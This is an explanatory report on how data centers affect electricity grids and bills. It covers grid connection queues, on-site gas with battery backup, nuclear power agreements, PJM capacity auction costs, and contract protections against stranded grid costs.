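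Operators have reasons to resist postponing work. A company that rents out space may not know which of its tenants' tasks can wait, and its contracts may include penalties for interruptions. Leaving chips idle also costs far more than it saves in electricity. The IEA therefore expects earlier grid access, more than payments for reducing demand, to persuade operators to postpone work. This makes sense given how much a year's delay in connecting to the grid costs.

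Speculative requests make the queues for grid connections hard to interpret. Requests to connect large electricity users to Texas's main grid rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, while the grid's record peak demand is 85 GW. Developers can apply in several places for one data center, and some projects are little more than plans. In April 2026, the trade newsletter Energy Central reported that a 17 GW site planned near Amarillo, Texas, had no tenant or buildings.

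In June 2026, FERC ordered six American grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads. The research group RMI reports that FERC proposed requiring deposits or project milestones to discourage duplicate requests, and completing connection studies in 60 to 90 days. These measures could quickly remove weak projects from the queue, but the remaining projects would still have to wait for any new power lines they needed.

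### On-site gas

Developers choose on-site gas mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Some want a permanent power plant, while others want one to run the site until the grid connection is ready and then serve as backup. A data center in Tennessee started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, then reduced its use of them once it had a 150 MW grid connection and 150 MW of batteries.

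Much more on-site gas capacity is planned for data centers than is being built. In April, the IEA counted more than 100 GW of planned capacity worldwide, only about 13 GW of it outside the United States. About 5.6 GW was under construction.

Satellite images of 63 planned power plants with a combined capacity of 50 GW gave a similar picture in February 2026:

| Stage | Share of capacity | Capacity |
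|---|---|---|
| Construction not started | 75% | 37.5 GW |
| Site preparation | 10% | 5 GW |
| Buildings visible | 11% | 5.5 GW |
| Completed | About 5% | 2.5 GW |

A year earlier, nearly 90% of this capacity had not reached site preparation. So construction is advancing, but the completed share did not grow during the year.

IEA slides from June 2026 show a pipeline of 47 GW of on-site gas projects in the United States, little more than half of the total implied by the April figures. The difference may come from which projects the IEA includes, but this is unconfirmed. For 2030, the IEA projects 15 to 27 GW worldwide, which is lower than either total. That would serve 9 to 20 GW of data center demand after allowing for spare turbines.

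Fuel prices explain why so few of these projects are in Europe. On-site gas power there would cost about $190 to $300 per MWh at grid-like reliability, compared with the $150 that industrial customers in the European Union pay on average. American developers also pay more for on-site power than they would for grid power, but their gas costs about a third as much as gas in Europe.

Data centers typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A gas turbine that is available 95% of the time is out of service for 18 days a year. Spare turbines solve this when machines fail independently, but not when they all depend on one pipeline and the gas stops flowing. The site then needs stored liquid fuel, backup diesel generators or a grid connection.

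AI computing can also make a site's electricity use jump in a fraction of a second, because thousands of chips often work on the same task and start or pause together. In one case the IEA cites, part of an AI training site went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second.

A gas turbine can't raise its output fast enough to match a jump like that. Aeroderivative turbines, adapted from aircraft engines, are among the faster types and can change their output by about 50% of capacity per minute. A 50 MW unit would need almost a minute to add 24 MW, roughly 230 times as long as the chips took. Until the turbine caught up, the shortfall could disrupt the site's power supply and strain the equipment.

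Batteries and capacitors respond almost instantly, so they can supply the extra power while the turbine speeds up and absorb the surplus when the chips pause. Operators can also smooth the load by keeping chips busy with useless calculations, but this wastes electricity. The IEA expects longer-duration battery storage at data centers to grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to between 20 and 25 GW in 2030.

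Batteries make on-site gas power workable, but they complicate the project. Because of the wait for turbines, on-site power saves time mainly for developers who already have turbines on order. For others, a non-firm grid connection may be faster.

### Nuclear agreements

Technology companies are signing more agreements with developers of small modular reactors (SMRs), which are smaller than conventional reactors and use factory-made parts. The IEA reports that conditional agreements to buy power from SMRs grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW in April 2026.

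Under a conditional agreement, a technology company expects to buy electricity if the developer builds the plant and meets certain terms. The IEA notes that the agreements for small modular reactors do not yet have firm financing. If a project fails, the developer and its investors bear most of the loss, along with any government that has supported it. The technology company loses much less, so companies can show interest in nuclear power through these agreements without paying for many reactors.

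A few large announcements can also change the total quickly. The IEA's list of recent agreements includes a plan by Deep Fission, an SMR developer, to supply 12.5 GW to data centers and other large loads. If the IEA counted that plan in full, it accounts for more than half of the 20 GW increase.

The agency expects the first commercial SMRs around 2030. It projects that nuclear generation for data centers will rise from 75 TWh today to nearly 120 TWh that year. Supplying the increase would take about 5.7 GW of reactors running 90% of the time. At the same rate, the 45 GW covered by SMR agreements would generate about 355 TWh a year, so the projection implies that little of that capacity will be operating by 2030.

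Contracts with existing nuclear plants covered less capacity, 7.1 GW from 2024 through the first quarter of 2026, but they were firmer, since most had reached a final investment decision. Microsoft's contract will support the restart of an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which the owner aims to complete in 2027. The restart would add electricity to the grid, whereas a contract with a plant that is already running adds none unless it pays for an upgrade or prevents the plant from closing.

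### Do data centers raise household bills?

Data centers have very likely raised bills in PJM's region, but there is little evidence that they do so everywhere. They push bills up through one mechanism and down through another, and which effect is larger depends largely on how much spare capacity the local grid has.

PJM's capacity auctions show most clearly how bills rise. PJM pays power plants to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and buys enough capacity to cover the total. When the forecast rises faster than supply, the price rises for all the capacity, including capacity from plants that have been running for decades.

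In July 2026, PJM's capacity auction for the year starting in June 2028 reached its price cap of $325 per MW per day. At that price, the 138,318 MW that PJM bought will cost $16.4 billion for the year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of this to data centers (Egan, 2026, *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*). Over the last four auctions, the monitor attributed $29.4 billion to data centers, or 46% of all capacity costs, according to BTW Media.

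The $6.3 billion equals about $94 for each of the 67 million people in PJM's region, but this is not an estimate of what households will pay, because businesses will pay much of it. Some buyers also avoid the auction price because they own power plants or have separate contracts (PJM, 2026). An energy company executive told Utility Dive that the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW industrial customer will rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028.

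High capacity prices have so far attracted very few new power plants, although they are meant to encourage construction. Power Magazine reports that only 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity cleared in the July auction, less than 0.4% of the total. PJM fell 6.8 GW short of its reliability requirement. The cap may have discouraged some investors, but timing is probably a bigger problem. The auction took place less than two years before the plants had to be available, while a new turbine takes about five years to arrive. Until more plants can open, most of the extra money goes to the owners of existing ones.

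Data centers are one of several causes of PJM's high prices. The IEA also mentions delays in connecting new power plants and a rule change that reduced how much capacity some gas plants could sell. The monitor's $6.3 billion is the difference in cost between the actual auction and a hypothetical one without data centers. It doesn't measure how other rules might have affected the remaining costs.

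The mechanism that lowers bills comes from fixed costs. Paying back the investment in power plants and grids usually accounts for 40% to 60% of an electricity system's costs, and these payments hardly change when customers use more electricity. A new customer that uses spare capacity therefore lowers the average cost for everyone. The following example uses invented numbers for a utility that sells 10 TWh a year before a data center arrives:

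| Situation | Yearly fixed costs | Sales | Fixed cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1 billion | 10 TWh | $100 |
| The data center uses spare capacity | $1 billion | 12 TWh | $83 |
| It requires $100 million a year of new investment | $1.1 billion | 12 TWh | $92 |
| It requires $300 million a year of new investment | $1.3 billion | 12 TWh | $108 |

Other customers benefit as long as fixed costs grow more slowly than sales, which grow by 20%. Whether they see that benefit depends on the regulator. *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* (Burgess, 2026) argues that some utilities are trying to set rates using new costs but old, lower sales figures. In the third case, this would mean dividing $1.1 billion by 10 TWh and charging $110 per MWh instead of $92. The utility would then collect $220 million a year more than its fixed costs.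 The article is an opinion piece, but the arithmetic is right.

Evidence from before 2025 gives some support to the more optimistic view. The IEA compared changes in electricity prices and demand from 2019 to 2024 and found only a weak relationship. American states with faster demand growth generally did not have larger price increases. In the European Union, prices often rose while demand was flat or falling, so data centers can't be the main explanation there.

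That comparison is limited because it uses averages for whole states and countries, does not adjust for fuel prices or taxes, and ends before June 2025, when customers began paying the capacity prices from the first of PJM's last four auctions. The pre-2025 evidence is therefore compatible with the auction results, which are a better guide to what PJM's customers will pay in the next few years.

Fast growth has not produced the same result in Texas. The state's main grid has no capacity market, and in March 2026, traders' prices for electricity delivered through 2030 were fairly flat. Traders apparently expected either that new solar farms, batteries and other plants would keep up with demand, or that many of the planned data centers would never open. These prices can change quickly, and they don't include the cost of new power lines.

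Neuman (2026) notes in *AI data centers* that it is hard to determine what residential customers pay and how much they benefit. A household's bill combines fuel, capacity, grid costs and taxes, and data centers can push some of these up and others down. In PJM, capacity costs have risen enough that a net increase in bills is more likely. The environmental group NRDC expects the latest auction to keep bills high there through May 2029.

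### If a data center closes early or is never built

Without special rules, other customers would probably pay for most of the unused grid equipment. A utility that has built a line with its regulator's approval can normally keep recovering the cost, even if the customer it built the line for has left. If a line lasts 40 years and customers pay for it in equal yearly amounts, half the cost is still unpaid when a 20-year contract ends.

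The IEA's cases for energy investment in data centers through 2030 range from about $0.5 trillion to $1 trillion. If utilities prepare for the highest case and the lowest occurs, they could have hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment with too few customers, at least for some years.

Regulators and utilities have responded mainly with contract terms:

- Collateral gives the utility money to claim if the developer never builds the data center.
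- Minimum bills, for up to 20 years, make the customer pay for reserved capacity even when it uses less.
- Exit fees recover part of the remaining cost if the data center closes early.

The IEA reports that 24 American states had approved or proposed some combination of these measures. They should protect utilities fairly well, but it is less certain that they will protect households. Few states legally require data centers to cover their full costs, and legislators in Georgia abandoned a proposal to stop utilities from passing those costs on to other consumers. Several technology companies signed a federal pledge to protect households, but it is voluntary.

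A company that has promised to pay may still dispute the amount. Utility Dive reports that Microsoft, which signed the pledge, objected to an agreement proposed by ATC, a Midwestern transmission company, that included a minimum transmission charge and an early termination fee. Microsoft argued that the fee would give ATC an unjustified windfall and that large customers could pay twice. It also said the agreement would not protect a local utility's retail customers from having to pay for the new facilities.

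Contract terms also do little to limit capacity costs, which are based on forecasts of demand. In PJM's December 2025 auction, the market monitor attributed $6.2 billion of the cost to data centers that did not yet exist, according to Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction*. If some of them never open, customers will still have paid higher prices because PJM expected them. An exit fee paid to a local utility would not automatically refund that money.

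Better forecasts would reduce this risk, and FERC's June 2026 orders could help by discouraging duplicate requests. Each grid operator has to develop its own rules because the orders do not impose one national tariff, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). The law firm Linklaters says the operators had until August 17 to respond. It is unconfirmed which rules FERC has since accepted.
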